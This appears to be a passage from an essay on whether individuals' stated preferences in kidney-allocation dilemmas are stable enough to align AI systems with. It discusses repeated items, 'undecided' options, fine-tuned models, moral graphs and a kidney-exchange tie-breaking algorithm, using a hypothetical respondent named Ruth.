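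Asking for a reflective answer assumes that reflection improves judgement. Sometimes it clearly does, for instance when Ruth notices that she misread an item. But when Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked some philosophers to reflect, those philosophers showed order effects as large as the philosophers who were not asked. The developer would also have to decide which arguments Ruth hears and when she has reflected enough, and those decisions could affect the result as much as her values do.

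There are also cases in which Ruth should give different answers because the situation has changed. Chen, Williams and colleagues, in *Local Justice and Machine Learning*, asked people to distribute a limited number of cures during an imaginary epidemic and modelled how earlier allocations affected their preferences. In the model, each group has a weight and a cap:

value of an allocation = sum over groups of weight × (share of the group cured, up to the cap)

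If Ruth gives the elderly the largest weight and a cap of 60 per cent, she will put them first until 60 per cent are cured and then switch to another group. Averaging her choices from before and after the switch would hide a rule that she followed perfectly. In a study of 33 people, preferences seemed to depend on the history of allocations, but the sample was too small to establish statistical significance.

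### Remedies and the faults they address

Repeating items measures how unstable answers are, though it doesn't make them more stable. In Keswani and colleagues' design, repeats took up 12 of the 60 choices in each session. They also help identify people whose choices a model will predict badly. A developer could use that information to decide when a system should act for Ruth and when it should ask her.

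Adding new items makes the weights more precise but doesn't settle close calls, and it helps with drift only if the new answers are collected later. It also has diminishing returns. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80 per cent of each interview, accuracy on the opinion survey fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. Toubia and colleagues tried about a dozen ways of presenting people's answers to a language model, and all scored between 68 and 72 per cent.

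Forced choices also record a preference when the respondent would rather not choose, a fault that an "undecided" option addresses. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, gave 122 people 15 kidney dilemmas. About half could flip a coin instead of choosing, and they did so in 275 of their 930 answers.

The results don't support treating people who chose a coin flip as indifferent and counting each flip as half a vote for each patient. Participants who had to choose picked the less popular patient 16.6 per cent of the time. In the group that could flip a coin, the figure would be 22.7 per cent if flips counted as half-votes and 11.3 per cent if they were ignored. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the undecided would have picked the more popular patient about 71 per cent of the time when forced, so they leaned one way without wanting to decide. The significance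 test seems to have treated each person's 15 answers as independent, so the evidence is weaker than the p-values imply.

McElfresh and colleagues modeled several reasons why people may be undecided. Each of the three responses (patient A, patient B or a coin flip) gets a score, and its probability is e raised to that score, divided by the sum of e raised to each of the three scores. In the pair where patient A would gain 20 life-years and patient B would gain 10 but has three dependents, B scores 0.5 higher than A with Ruth's weights. Suppose flipping a coin has a score of 0.5.

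- If she is undecided when the patients are close overall, picking B scores 0.5 and picking A scores −0.5. She flips a coin 42 per cent of the time.
- If she is undecided when each patient is better in some respect, each patient's score depends on their worst comparison. B is worse by 1.0 on life-years and A is worse by 1.5 on dependents. She flips a coin 74 per cent of the time.

The two models make different predictions when B has six dependents. In the first, Ruth now flips a coin only 18 per cent of the time, because B is far ahead. In the second, she flips more often than before, 80 per cent of the time, because B still gains fewer life-years. A system that treats every coin flip as a near-tie would misunderstand someone who fits the second model.

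Language models don't pick up this behaviour easily. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave kidney dilemmas to models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models rarely chose to flip a coin, and rewording the option made little difference. The researchers then fine-tuned smaller models on 30 answers from each of 132 people and tested them on 10 more from each person. The best model's accuracy rose from 58 to 77 per cent when people had to choose and from 45 to 66 per cent when they could flip a coin, which was about as accurate as a simple decision tree.

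After fine-tuning, the models did express indecision, but more than 60 per cent of their coin flips came on dilemmas where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75 per cent of the person's own flips. Part of this failure was probably unavoidable, because the models were given pooled answers that did not identify who gave them, and people may differ in what makes them undecided. An "undecided" option records Ruth's views more accurately, but a model still needs enough of her own data to predict when she will be undecided.

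Asking for reasons is the most direct way to find out why an answer changed. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) had a chatbot interview 500 Americans about how an AI should respond to three divisive requests, including one for advice about abortion. The chatbot turned each person's reasons into a value, a short statement of what to attend to, such as whether the reply helps someone find people with more life experience. Participants then judged which of two such values was wiser in a given context. The researchers combined these judgements into a "moral graph" that could serve as a target for training.

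Most participants (89.1 per cent) felt well represented, and 89 per cent thought the final graph was fair even if their own value was not voted the wisest. These are good results for legitimacy, but they don't show that people would give the same reasons a month later. Choice blindness also means that people's agreement with a chatbot's summary is limited evidence that the summary is right. Participants said the interview had given them a better idea of what mattered to them. That may be valuable, but it suggests that the interview partly formed the values it recorded.

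People's stated reasons can also fail to match their choices. In the study by Keswani and colleagues, the people with the most stable answers gave the least accurate accounts of how much each feature had influenced them. They used few features but reported that more mattered. The difference between groups was small, and it disappeared when people ranked the features instead of rating them. A developer could still use stated reasons to explain why an answer changed, but should check them against the person's later choices.

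Finally, a researcher could show people contradictions they haven't noticed and let them say whether one answer was a slip, whether they changed their mind or whether the case is too close to call. Keswani and colleagues suggest this for some of the unstable participants but didn't test it. A good test would be to show half the participants their contradictions and then give everyone new pairs a few weeks later. If the corrected answers predicted the new choices better than the uncorrected ones did, the corrections would reflect lasting priorities. If not, people may have resolved their contradictions arbitrarily to appear consistent.

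### The case for carrying on

Instability would matter less if it affected only choices that people consider nearly equal. Keswani and colleagues found that answers were less stable when a person's fitted scores for the two patients were closer. If a system chooses the wrong patient in a near-tie, the mistake is small by that person's own standards. When the difference is large, the person's answers are stable and the system can predict them well.

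This is a good argument, but a near-tie in the model isn't always a small matter, because it only means that the difference is small compared with the noise in Ruth's answers. If two patients were identical except that one would gain ten more years of life, Ruth, with her weight of 0.1 per life-year, would still pick the other patient 27 per cent of the time. Ten years of life is not a trivial difference, and Ruth would probably agree.

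The other reason to carry on is that a population's preferences can be steady even when individuals waver. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) used pooled preferences in a way that depends very little on any one person's answers. A kidney exchange arranges swaps between patients whose willing donors have the wrong blood or tissue type. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor of type B, while two others have type B and donors of type A. The first patient can swap with either of the others but not both. Either swap allows two transplants, so an algorithm that only maximises the number of transplants would choose between them arbitrarily.

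The researchers broke such ties with survey answers. They asked 289 people to choose between patients who differed in age, drinking and general health, and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the 8,092 choices to estimate a weight for each type of patient. Their algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants. It then selects, from the solutions that reach that number, the one whose patients have the highest total weight. A patient with a high weight can therefore never displace two patients with lower weights. The researchers thought it would be inappropriate to allow this because the survey had never asked people to compare different numbers of patients.

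In simulations of five years of matching, the original algorithm and the new one each matched about 62 per cent of patients. The new one matched young, healthy, light drinkers nearly twice as often as old, heavy drinkers with a history of cancer. Replacing the weights with almost equal ones in the same order hardly changed the results. The system therefore needs only the public's ranking of the eight types of patient, so there is no need to separate strong preferences from consistent answers.

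Random noise probably didn't determine that ranking. Each type appeared in 2,023 comparisons, and types next to each other in the ranking differed by at least seven percentage points in how often people chose them. But each person answered only once, so the study doesn't show that the ranking would be the same a year later. Pooling people's answers also doesn't remove biases that most respondents share, such as an effect of wording, and it overrides people who disagree with the majority. The researchers presented the system as a proof of concept and said that a real exchange would need to consult patients, donors and surgeons.

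### Are choices the wrong target?

Measuring choices better would not solve the problem if preferences are a poor representation of human values, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) argues. Some values may have no common scale, and a preference between two options leaves out the reasons that make one seem kinder or fairer than the other. The paper proposes aligning AI systems to standards suited to their social roles, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on.

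On this view, it hardly matters whether Ruth's priorities are stable. A system that allocates kidneys has a public role, and we would normally expect a doctor in that role to follow rules that patients could examine and challenge rather than her own priorities, however consistent they were.

The objection is strong against systems that make public decisions in one person's name, but weaker where the decision properly belongs to that person, such as what treatment she should receive if she can't speak for herself. The system should then follow her own priorities, so it has to learn them. Public decisions based on standards still require measurement too. A rule that considers both waiting time and life expectancy needs a weight for each, and the people who negotiate those weights may change their minds from one meeting to the next.

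Freedman and colleagues' tie-breaker combines the two approaches. The designers chose the rule that as many patients as possible should receive a kidney, and they use survey preferences only to break ties between solutions that satisfy it. This limits the harm from unstable answers, but the designers still have to defend the rule to patients who might have preferred a different one.
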